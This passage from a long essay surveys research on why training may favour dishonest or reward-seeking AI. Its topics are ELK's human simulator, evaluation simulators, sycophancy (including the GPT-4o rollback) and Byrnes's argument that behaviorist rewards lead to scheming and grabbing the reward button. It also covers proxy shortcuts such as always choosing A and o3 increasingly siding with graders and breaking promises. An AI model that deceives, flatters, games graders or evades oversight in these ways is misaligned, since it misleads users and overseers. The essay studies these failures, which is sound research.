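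At 50 bits per concept, Carlsmith's estimate for a pointer, the translator is far shorter than the simulator. At 100,000 bits per concept, the translator is longer if it has to cover everything, but much shorter if it has to answer only one question. In the last row, the simulator is shorter in both cases.

Nobody knows which row is realistic. Christiano and colleagues say that the physics example isn't particularly realistic, and that it couldn't continue forever because the physical world has finite complexity. They worry more about messy mismatches that have nothing to do with levels of physics. They also think it's already plausible that translation would be quite complex for existing networks. But their method was to reject any approach that could conceivably fail, so the counterexample shows only that simplicity can pick the simulator, not how often it would. The other penalties they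 consider, such as one on running time, don't guarantee the translator either.

One reply is that the translator can't be arbitrarily complicated compared with the predictor. If "what the predictor knows" means information it uses to make good predictions, then the predictor's computations must already handle that information. The translator should need at most some fraction of the predictor's complexity to extract it, plus an amount that depends on the human's concepts. Learning the predictor and the translator together might then be only slightly harder than learning the predictor alone.

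This would make honesty feasible, but not the shortest option. If the fraction were 0.1%, the translator for a predictor of a trillion bits could take a billion bits, the same as the human model in the table. For a predictor a thousand times larger, it could take a trillion. Developers could easily accommodate a translator of that size, but a training method that favors the shorter reporter would still select the simulator.

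The simulator may also become more complex if the people who supply the answers have better AI assistants each year, because it then has to copy better-informed people. That would favor the translator, but there may be a limit to how much people can learn even with help. The assistants may also share most of their parameters with the predictor, in which case copying an assisted human would require little that the predictor doesn't already contain.

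All of this assumes that the reporter must contain its own model of a person. Christiano argued in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* that an AI whose job involves predicting people already has one. The vault's predictor probably has to anticipate guards and robbers, so it may contain a good part of a human model. The billion bits in the last column could then shrink to little more than a pointer to that model, and the human simulator would be shorter than a full translator in every row.

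But a model of people could also shorten the translator. To predict what a guard will believe after walking into the vault and looking around, the predictor has to connect its own representation of the room to the guard's concept of a diamond. A translator could reuse that connection by predicting what a person with a clear view would see. It would still need to specify what counts as a clear view, and there may be no such connection to reuse for facts that no person can perceive. The situation then resembles the critic's, where the two rules have similar lengths and small differences decide between them.

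### What feedback can't settle

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove two results about what feedback can achieve without help from inductive bias. In one of their examples, an agent labels code as correct or faulty. A human engineer supplies the training labels, and the developers want the agent to also judge code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

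They describe the situation with a *causal influence diagram*, a Bayes net with added nodes for the agent's decisions and rewards. Let Y be whether the code is really correct, E the engineer's verdict, and D the agent's answer. The agent earns 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable,

D = the value y that maximises P(Y = y | what the agent observes),

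where P comes from the agent's own model of the world. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives

D = the value y that maximises P(E = y | what the agent observes).

This is the human simulator again, except that the evaluator doesn't have to be a human.

An evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* if, somewhere in training, the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's label. Suppose a code snippet has a bug that appears only when two processes run at once, and the engineer evaluating it usually misses such bugs. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the code is faulty and a 95% chance that the engineer will label it correct. Answering "correct" then has an expected reward of 0.95, while the honest answer, "faulty", has an expected reward of 0.05.

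Random slips don't have this effect. If the engineer judges perfectly but presses the wrong key 5% of the time, the probability of a "faulty" label is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. The agent still does best by giving its honest answer.

An agent is *robustly capable* if its behaviour earns the highest possible expected reward on every distribution in question. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every such agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. This is the same pressure as in the 50-bit example, but simplicity has no initial advantage here because the theorem applies to agents that have already reached the optimum, which a real agent may not do.

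The formal theorem also assumes only that the agent is optimal on a training distribution that contains the mistakes, and it proves dishonesty only there. An agent could copy the engineer's blind spot for that sort of bug and report its own best guess about everything else after training. The rule "Be honest, with these exceptions" would fit the labels perfectly. Whether training finds that rule or the full simulator depends partly on how simple the rule is, and so on how long its list of exceptions is.

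Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Honesty and simulation then earn the same reward on all the training data, so a training strategy that is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents may produce the simulator. The proof uses two reward functions, one for truth and one for agreement with the evaluator, which favour the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour in at least one situation outside it.

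The result depends mostly on how "indifferent" is defined. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either, so it is hardly surprising that it may output the wrong one. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. The theorem itself requires the indifference condition. It also gives no probability for the bad outcome, so it would hold whether training produced the simulator once in a million runs or every time.

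So the theorem doesn't account for inductive bias. If developers could show that their method reliably favors the honest agent, they would no longer be indifferent in the sense the theorem requires, and it wouldn't apply. If the method favors the simulator, their position is worse than the theorem implies.

The other assumptions mostly make the problem easier than it would be in practice. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers share one set of variables, and that each question names one of them unambiguously. This removes the translation problem that the vault counterexample depends on. They also assume that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. Theorem 5.1 requires that the agent makes a single decision, that its answer affects only its reward, and that the best behaviour changes when circumstances do. The theorem holds for almost all diagrams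 that meet these conditions.

Even when shared variables remove the need for translation, it is hard to see a simplicity prior strongly favouring honesty. The agent can answer honestly by looking up the variable that the question names, but it can also say what people will believe by looking up the evaluator's verdict, which is a variable in the same diagram, so the two approaches probably differ little in length.

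### Does honesty carry over in experiments?

A direct translator needs an internal representation to translate, and there is good evidence that language models often represent the right answer even when they give a wrong one. Mallen and colleagues tested this early on with "quirky" language models, which they had trained to make systematic errors in some contexts. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), *linear probes* could recover correct answers from the models' internal activity even when the output was wrong. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, which makes it about as simple as a reporter can be. So a very short translator existed for those models and questions. But the researchers found it by probing the models' internal activity, which doesn't show that ordinary training would lead a model to use it.

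Larger models tend to have more accurate beliefs, but this alone doesn't make them report those beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy, meaning whether a model's beliefs are correct, from honesty, meaning whether it sticks to them under pressure to say something else. Across 27 models, accuracy had a rank correlation of 87.3% with the amount of computation used in training. Honesty did not follow the same pattern, and no model in the main comparison was honest in more than 46% of cases. Those models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, and the difference between the two patterns is the more useful finding.

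Better evidence on inductive bias comes from training a model on flawed labels and checking whether it learns the flaws. Burns and colleagues (2023) studied "weak-to-strong generalization" by training strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models corrected some of the weak models' errors, and they did better if they had first been trained on unlabelled text related to the task. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) take this as evidence that a model can correct errors when its earlier training makes the intended concept look simpler than the teacher's mistaken version. But the strong models also copied some errors, and Harris and colleagues expect this wherever a simple bad rule, such as agreeing with the user, accounts for a lot of the reward.

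Their own experiment rewarded agreeing with the user, even when the user was wrong. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. When the user was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of s for agreeing, where s was a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that represented how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the user was right, agreeing earned at least 1 and disagreeing earned nothing. If s is spread evenly over that range, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it, so a model that can't see s gains nothing by correcting the user.

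The model already tended to agree, and training without information about the evaluator's suggestibility barely changed its rate of wrongly agreeing, which was 47.4% before training and 47.9% afterwards. In another version, each prompt included a label stating how suggestible the evaluator was. When the researchers then tested the model with a label it had never seen in training, for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, the rate fell to 21.6% and accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. Shuffled labels had no such effect. The improvement is an average over nine training runs. The model learned to use the label in six of them and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

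The labelled model learned to give the answer that suits the evaluator described in the prompt. That makes it an evaluation simulator, so I wouldn't say honesty won here. The researchers then had it simulate an evaluator who always rewards the truth. This is a clever use of the simulator, and it may be practical when developers can describe the flaw in their feedback. The method also depends on the model having a good idea of what a better evaluator would say, which is easy for one-digit sums.

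Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether methods for getting a language model to pick out the truth still work when something else is more prominent in the model's internal activity. They used pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and tried several ways of getting the model to pick the right one. Some methods used no labels. Another was an easy-to-hard probe, which they trained on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger and then applied to the maths problems.

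The researchers then added a distraction to one of the two solutions, chosen at random. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The most damaging distraction was information about what somebody believes, and in the critic argument, saying what people will believe is the goal next to honesty.

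Similarly, when the prompt asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. No method was reliable across all the tests, and combining several methods only partly helped.

Encouragingly, the probe trained only on number comparisons could also tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. It gave the safe sequence a better score in about 87% of safe-malicious pairs in a model with 70 billion parameters and 67% in a model with 8 billion, where guessing would give 50%. This fits the idea that larger models have a more general representation of truth, though it is a single comparison. Canavan and colleagues tested only prompts and probes, without fine-tuning (further training of the whole model), so their results show which concepts are easy to find in a model, not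 which one it would adopt as a goal.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to be honest on 770 short conversations about school-level facts, and the honesty carried over surprisingly far. In half of the conversations the model gave a false answer, and in all of them it then told the truth when the user asked whether its answer had been correct. The researchers then gave the fine-tuned model long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking flights only on one airline even though its flights cost far more, and told it to keep the objective confidential.

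Before the training, the model always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards it nearly always admitted having one, and it made false admissions in at most 1% of the cases where there was nothing to admit. The combined score for catching real objectives without false alarms rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. The model had become more honest about its behaviour, but it pursued the secret objectives as often as before.

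If the model had learned to say whatever the person asking would believe, it should have kept denying the objective, since a denial was believable. Its admissions are evidence against the crudest version of the rival rule, at least for a model that starts from human text and a lot of earlier training. They don't rule out a subtler version, in which the model says what a fully informed grader would mark as correct. The secret objective was written in the model's instructions, where a grader could have read it, so a model following that rule would have made the same admissions.

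## Doing what people want compared with winning their approval

In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, Skade reads "do what the human wants" as doing what the person would like if they knew all the consequences. This reading also requires a fully informed judge, but the person who rates the toy chatbot gives a reward on reading the text, knowing only what they knew before and what the text has just told them.

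### What the critic would have to compute

Let L(t, k) be how much a person likes text t when they know k. The two goals differ only in k:

approval(t) = L(t, what the person knows on reading t)

want(t) = L(t, what the person would know after seeing everything that follows from t)

The world-model already has to estimate whether the user will like a text, because the user's reply depends on it, so the critic can get approval almost directly from the world-model. To score what the user wants, the critic needs a forecast of what the user will do with the text and what will result, possibly months later. It also needs a prediction of how someone who understood all this would react, although no such person appears in the training conversations. Skade expects a world-model to predict such things well, but still thinks that what the user wants is a more complex concept than whether the user likes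 a text on reading it, and that liking also predicts reward better.

"All the consequences" also leaves a lot unsettled. A person on a strict diet may regret it after a week and be grateful after a year. The consequences can also include changes in the person's values. Someone the chatbot talks into a new religion may be delighted, even if the prospect would have horrified them when they first asked their question. The rule has to specify whose judgement counts, and when, and each choice makes it longer. It might still be short for a world-model that had already learned a single concept of what is good for someone.

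Honesty and believability were about equally complex for the critic, so they were nearly tied when the rater made no mistakes. Winning approval is probably simpler to describe than doing what people want, as well as a better fit to flawed rewards. It would keep its advantage in simplicity even if every reward in training happened to match what the rater would have wanted with full knowledge.

An obvious remedy is to ask for the rating later. A rater who scores the diet after a year knows much more about its consequences, so the reward is closer to what they want. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, expects an AI motivated by immediate approval to be sycophantic, and one motivated by eventual approval to brainwash people, since that would also please them in the end. His worry is about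 AI far more capable than a chatbot. For a system that can't do much to change people's minds, late ratings look like a clear improvement, though they are slow and expensive to collect.

### Following instructions as intended

Skade challenges anyone who thinks "follow instructions as intended" is simple to say how a critic would evaluate it. A first attempt might require the critic to know what the user meant and, for cases the user didn't think of, what they would have said if asked. The critic would then have to check the reply and its consequences against both.

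This still requires imagining a conversation, but that is a much smaller task than forecasting the user's next year. It also has an advantage over "what the human wants", because the user forms the intention before the chatbot answers, so later persuasion can't change it. The world-model probably represents part of it already, because it has to predict replies such as "No, I meant the other one."

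The nearby concept is "do what the user will accept as following the instruction", which requires the critic to consider only what the user will notice.

Suppose a job applicant writes, "Fix the grammar in my cover letter, but keep my wording." The letter opens with a joke about their last boss. The applicant is proud of the joke, but the world-model predicts that it will keep them from getting the interview.

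| Reply | Do they like it on reading? | Would they like it if they knew the consequences? | Is it what they intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the grammar and praises the joke | Very much | No, they lose the interview | The grammar is; they didn't ask for praise |
| Corrects the grammar and warns them about the joke | Somewhat | Yes, if they take the advice | Yes |
| Corrects the grammar and quietly cuts the joke | Yes, if they don't notice | Probably, since they get the interview | No |

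A rater who scores the reply as soon as they read it rewards the praise. A critic that scored replies by what the applicant wants might score secretly cutting the joke above warning about it, since the applicant could ignore a warning. Following the instruction "as intended" rules out the secret cut, because the applicant said to keep their wording. It allows the warning, because the applicant would surely have said yes if asked whether they wanted to hear about such a problem. But if the critic has learned only what the applicant will accept as following the instruction, it will allow the secret cut as long as the applicant doesn't reread the opening.

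One hope is that an AI will learn the intended goal first and the flaws in the feedback later, so that developers can stop training in between. In John Wentworth's version of this, from his 2020 post "Alignment by Default", a model of human values is simpler to learn, while a model of how the developers collected their data is more complicated but fits better. Byrnes discusses this version in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) and asks why the goal we want should be simpler than similar goals. He is fairly sure that an AI would learn not to get caught misleading people before it learned not to mislead them, because people show annoyance as soon as they catch it.

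The same reasoning applies to the letter. The applicant's pleasure shows in their next message, but the lost interview may never come up in the conversation. If the critic learns to value approval first, stopping training early only preserves that mistake.

### Why people behave well when nobody is looking

People seem to be a counterexample to this. Children learn manners largely through praise and scolding, yet most grow into adults who will return a lost wallet when they could easily keep it, so they appear to have learned the norm itself.

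Byrnes offers an explanation in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025). He treats the brain as having a reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. One part of it, which he calls "Approval Reward", makes you feel good if another person seems pleased and bad if she doesn't. It is strongest when the two of you are paying attention to each other, but it carries over to times when she is absent and you only imagine what she would think.

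Byrnes thinks this probably happens thousands of times a day and accounts for much of human social life, including less attractive parts such as seeking status and dodging blame. It also leads people to take pride in following norms. For example, Byrnes thinks somebody saving for a car they will buy in three months is already being rewarded, because they are proud of the plan and can imagine their friends admiring it.

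This hypothesis relies on groups of brain cells whose existence Byrnes infers. The psychologist Daniel Sznycer, whom Estrada quotes in an article for the University of California, Santa Barbara, also describes pride as "an internal reward" that draws us towards acts others value. His colleague Leda Cosmides adds that people can't rely on trial and error alone to learn what brings approval. These comments support Byrnes's view of what pride is for, but they don't address how the brain produces it.

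How pride works matters for the comparison between winning people's approval and doing what they want. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes imagines that Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh to think him honest. He could trick Hugh into thinking so, and Hugh would be pleased. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan immediately feels bad, so Alex is inclined to drop it.

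The imagined Hugh knows everything Alex knows, including the trick, so Alex is consulting something much closer to want(t) than to approval(t), even though he learned it from ordinary approval. If Byrnes is right, people acquire the more complicated concept because their reward depends on what they think about as well as how others react.

### The robot and the button

Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose reward button you secretly press whenever you notice it following the rules. He expects the robot to want you to notice it following the rules, and to be ruthless and deceptive underneath. He doesn't think it would come to take pride in following them.

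You have to press the button secretly because a robot that knew about it would want the button press itself. *Reward button alignment* compares the button to an addictive drug, because after a few presses the robot wants you to press it again. Byrnes expects such a robot to eventually grab the button.

Even if the button is hidden, the reward depends on what you notice. If the robot follows the rules 100 times and you notice 60 of them, "you noticed me following the rules" predicts the reward every time, while "I followed the rules" is wrong 40 times. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. As he argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), a penalty for lying then looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying.

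Byrnes argues that a simplicity prior need not lead this AI to learn "follow the rules" rather than "follow the rules unless nobody will find out", even if the first is simpler. He says a prior can break a tie when there is no evidence, but this AI has evidence for the exception because it has broken rules and got away with it. He also sees no difficulty in learning the exception, since a game-playing program can learn that Pac-Man's ghosts are bad to touch except when they turn blue.

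He thinks setting traps for the robot doesn't fix this. A prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes still wants to leave. If a riot empties the prison and a bus is waiting outside, he gets on. His failed attempts taught him which escapes don't work. The analogy is a little unfair, because the prisoner wanted freedom long before anyone punished him, whereas training is supposed to shape what the robot wants. Still, it shows that punishment can improve someone's judgement of the risks without changing their aims.

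People also get away with things, yet they don't learn the same lesson. Byrnes suggests an explanation for compassion in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, and it may apply to pride too. He thinks the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings only while someone is present, and that at other times this learned model still produces feelings but doesn't update. Someone can therefore go years without facing consequences for betraying an absent friend and still feel bad at the thought.

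### Could a machine learn kindness without the human reward?

Some people think this account overstates how much is innate. They argue that the innate reward function must be fairly simple and that most human kindness comes from experience and culture, so a machine could learn kindness from the same material. People write constantly about what they value, so there is plenty of data. Recognising a good outcome is also usually easier than bringing one about, and developers control what a machine sees far more closely than parents control what a child sees.

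The weak step in the argument is inferring that the reward isn't very important because it is simple. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, has about the simplest reward possible: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Its learned judgements of positions contain millions of bits, but if you swap the signs of the reward, the same learning method will produce a program that tries to lose. Supporters of the learning view reply that this is an extreme change, and that learned values might survive smaller ones. They may be right, but someone still has to show that the difference between a human reward and a button is small enough for that.

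Sociopaths offer some evidence on the other side. On the theory that Skade shares with Byrnes, they have very little Approval Reward, and Skade's impression is that they mostly don't value social norms for their own sake. They grow up among the same people and rules as everyone else, so exposure alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a person value norms this way. This evidence is suggestive at best, because sociopaths may differ from other people in several ways, and we infer their lack of Approval Reward partly from the behaviour it is meant to explain.

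Language models don't clearly fall on either side. They learn by imitating people who do have Approval Reward, and Byrnes agrees that they show some of the behaviour that goes with it. Many people find this hopeful, while others expect the behaviour to break down as the models become more capable. Byrnes takes no position, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general AI. They have kept improving since he wrote that, so they may be the most important case.

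### Doubts about copying the human mechanism

For AI systems that learn mainly by reinforcement, Byrnes expects no Approval Reward unless programmers deliberately build it in, and nobody knows how to do that. The details of how it works in humans are still unclear, and an AI wouldn't grow up in a human body or at human speed.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes asks what would happen if somebody gave an AI such drives. He thinks developers could choose whose approval the AI cares about, say Hugh's, but would have little control over what it does to get it. Every occasion when Hugh approves involves him expressing approval, but not every one involves honesty or integrity. Byrnes therefore expects the AI to learn to come across well to Hugh rather than to be what Hugh admires, which is the critic's problem again.

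Another doubt concerns AIs much more capable than the people around them. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. Such an AI could make plans in which getting caught was practically impossible, so it might never picture this. But Byrnes also dislikes lying to people who wouldn't mind, and is happy to disagree openly with people who will think less of him for it, which looks more like pride than fear. He concludes that some motives of this kind could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in the right kind of setup.

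The AI would also need to care about the right beings. People mostly feel nothing for bacteria, and an AI with a poor sense of which beings matter could feel nothing for people, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Readers of his essays have also objected that nothing keeps the imagined judge accurate. If the Hugh in Alex's head drifts from what is actually good, there may be no feedback to correct him. One reader described deliberately swapping the imagined judge for a fictional character and then starting to feel proud of selfish acts. This is only an anecdote, but an AI might make such a swap much more easily than a person could.

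Byrnes would prefer to start from a different drive. He suspects his honesty grew out of a strong dislike of being confused, which became pride in working things out and telling people about them. He would like an AI to develop the same way, into what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". Such an AI would tell the applicant about the joke and keep pressing the point. An AI that prided itself on being helpful in the ordinary sense might let it go, because people don't usually see such persistence as kind. Byrnes expects this plan to fail too, but thinks the others are worse.

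### Flattery in a deployed assistant

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

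The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says, in an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the terms used above, OpenAI had given more weight to a reward based on what people know just after reading an answer.

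The tests before release had the same weakness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI told its testers to concentrate on tone and style and gave them no specific instructions about sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had rated it well in A/B tests, in which different users get different versions.

Users' approval helped to launch a model that the company withdrew within days. This is good evidence that people can like answers that don't serve them well, and that a change in the reward can shift a model towards giving answers people like. It is much weaker evidence about simplicity. If thumbs-up ratings favoured flattery, then flattery scored better, and the model's inductive bias didn't have to decide between equally rewarded behaviours.

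We also can't tell from this whether the model learned to predict what each user would like or just picked up a habit of praising and agreeing. The complaints suggest it was at least partly habit, because a good predictor of approval would have toned down the flattery for users who hated it.

The cover letter could serve as a test. Two applicants would give an assistant the same letter, one after saying they love encouragement and the other after saying they can't stand it. An assistant that warns both about the joke is acting on what they want. If it warns only the applicant who dislikes encouragement, it is probably predicting approval, and if it praises the joke to both, it has a habit of giving praise.

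## Doing the task compared with pursuing a proxy or the reward itself

Users' ratings had rewarded GPT-4o for flattery, so better ratings would have helped. But a system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is always correct.

In the 2022 coin experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the reward was correct throughout training, yet the agent ignored the coin once the researchers moved it. It still ran competently to the old spot. Competent pursuit of an unintended goal is part of what researchers mean by goal misgeneralisation, which distinguishes this agent from one that fails because it bumps into walls.

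*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses when this can happen. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. "Go to the corner" is then a *proxy goal* because it calls for much the same behaviour as "go to the cheese" in most training mazes, but very different behaviour in some new ones.

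Let α be the share of training mazes in which the cheese is not in the corner, and let ε be how far below the best possible average score training is allowed to stop, with scores running from 0 to 1. If α ≤ ε, training can produce a mouse that always heads for the corner. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere in 5 mazes out of 1,000, this mouse loses at most 0.005 on average, so it can result from training that stops within 0.01 of the best score. Idealised training would eventually correct the mouse's behaviour in those five mazes, but real training may stop too soon. The theorem shows only that the wrong goal can survive training. Which goal the mouse learns depends on inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave out of their model.

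### Red crosses and blue diamonds

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, investigated how that bias affects which goal an agent learns. They trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. An agent saw a picture of the maze and received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. The maze contained no other object, so an agent would earn the same reward whether its goal was "go to red things", "go to crosses" or "go to red crosses".

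Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 possible combinations of three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy on a second object, for a total of 108 agents. To test what the agents had learned, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, including pairs with a colour and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

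The agents might have behaved erratically, since nothing in training had rewarded them for choosing consistently between objects. But their choices were fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess player's rating, using three quarters of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties, the object with the higher score was the one the agent preferred 89.7% of the time. (This figure is for a larger group of about 300 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze.)

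Shape usually mattered more than colour. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, but the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Both agents had the same kind of network and the same rewards, so even in this setting there is no general answer to whether colour or shape is the simpler goal. Black had the least influence of any feature. The maze walls were also black, so the colour was a poor guide to where the object was.

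Earlier goals persisted too. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still pursued blue things and diamonds far more than an agent trained only on the cross.

Brown and Young explain these results with a small mathematical model. Every feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object raises both until the object's value reaches a fixed target. If all features are equally easy to learn, each of the two gains

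(target − object's current value) / 2.

Suppose the target is 10 and every feature starts at 0. The table shows what three agents would then value.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

In the second row, the agent already values red at 5 when it first meets a red cross. Only 5 points are left to learn, and they are split evenly between red and cross, so the agent never values crosses much. Although its latest training was on red crosses, it would choose a red diamond (12.5) over a red cross (10).

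The real agents followed this pattern. When the two objects shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. When the objects had nothing in common, the order made little difference, as the formula predicts. The full model also lets some features be more salient, or easier to learn, than others, and small differences in salience have a large effect. If shape were twice as salient as colour, it would get 8 of the 10 points.

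Training history as a whole mattered more than its order. A version of the model given only the last stage of training predicted the agents' choices much worse than the full model, but a version given both stages without their order did almost as well.

What counts as a simple goal for one of these agents therefore depends on its network and on what it has already learned to value. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to their use of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, and an agent with a different design might prefer colour. They trained only one agent for each history and tested only in mazes, so these preferences may not carry over to other systems. The blocking effect is more likely to carry over, because it requires only a learner that stops adjusting once its existing goals earn the reward.

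### Always choose A

Language models can also learn an arbitrary proxy from correct rewards. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions with the right answer always at option A. They rewarded models for choosing the right option, then tested them on new problems with the options shuffled.

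Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on the shuffled problems fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the share of its answers that were A rose from 26% to 94%. Several other small models changed in the same way, but larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems.

"Choose A" is about as simple as a rule can be, but it also earned more reward than solving the problems, so its success can't be credited to simplicity alone. A model that solves 82% of the problems earns the reward 82% of the time by solving them, and every time by choosing A. A model that rarely makes mistakes has less to gain from the shortcut, which may partly explain why the larger Qwen models didn't adopt it. It can't be the whole explanation, since Mishra and colleagues found that size alone didn't determine which models adopted the shortcut.

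The models could still do the maths. Qwen2.5-3B often worked out the right number in its written reasoning and then chose A anyway. Another language model, used to judge the reasoning, found this mismatch in 66% of the answers, while a stricter check that looked only for the right number found it in 19%. The reward in training depended only on the option chosen, so it did not favour choices that matched the reasoning.

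The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, the share of questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered with A rose from 27% to 77%. Mishra and colleagues then gave the model a single moral question with a harmful option and an honest one. It chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that was option A, and never when it was option B. One question is little evidence about a model's values, but swapping the options showed that their position decided the answer.

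Further training on shuffled problems stopped only some models from favouring A. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on the non-maths questions.

### The reward as a goal

A developer who notices that the correct answer is always A can shuffle the options, and one who notices that the coin is always in the same place can move it. Changing the training examples in this way doesn't work when the rival goal is the reward itself.

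*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader (whatever scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Suppose developers add training examples to separate "do the task" from "get the reward". They have to grade those examples too, and a reward-seeker that predicts the grades correctly will get full marks on all of them. Where the grader makes a mistake, the reward-seeker scores higher than a model that does the task.

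A reward-seeker loses marks only if it misjudges the grader, which does happen. OpenAI gives the example of a model that recognises an alignment test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. Further training tends to correct such errors, which makes the model better at getting reward but doesn't make it seek reward any less.

How hard it is to represent the goal of getting reward depends on the system. Brown and Young's agents saw only pictures of mazes. They had no obvious way to form a concept of a training process that handed out points, so they learned goals about colours and shapes. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how developers train AI. If its world-model already contains the concept "what the grader rewards", the goal needs only a pointer to that concept. Carlsmith estimates that this pointer should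 be about as short as one to "what the user asked for". A reward-seeker does need some extra computation to work out what each grader rewards, but this may be easy on a programming task where the grader just runs a set of tests.

Reward-seeking also works in every training environment, so a model that learns it can use one rule for maths, programming and conversation. This should make a learning method biased towards simple rules more likely to produce it, although "do what was asked" is just as general.

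A model might still not learn to pursue reward, because it can earn high rewards without any concept of reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same research, Højmark and colleagues describe a model that marks difficult software tests to be skipped. The model is cheating, but it may do so out of habit, without considering what the grader rewards. The blocking effect in the mazes suggests another reason. If a model already tends to do what users ask, and this earns most of the available reward, further training will teach it little about reward.

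To measure reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated

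grader gap = (share of comprehensions if the grader likes them) − (share of comprehensions if the grader dislikes them).

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preferences, negative if it follows the users', and zero if it ignores both. The researchers could have stated the preferences in the prompt instead, but models often treat such statements as a possible test.

They applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a reinforcement-learning run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the invented documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the developer. So the model hadn't just become more responsive to whatever it had read about authority.

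Another test measured how often the model would break an explicit promise to complete a task. A late version broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Before reading any of the documents, the late version had broken the promise nearly 87% of the time, so by default it behaved much as if it expected a reward for finishing the task.

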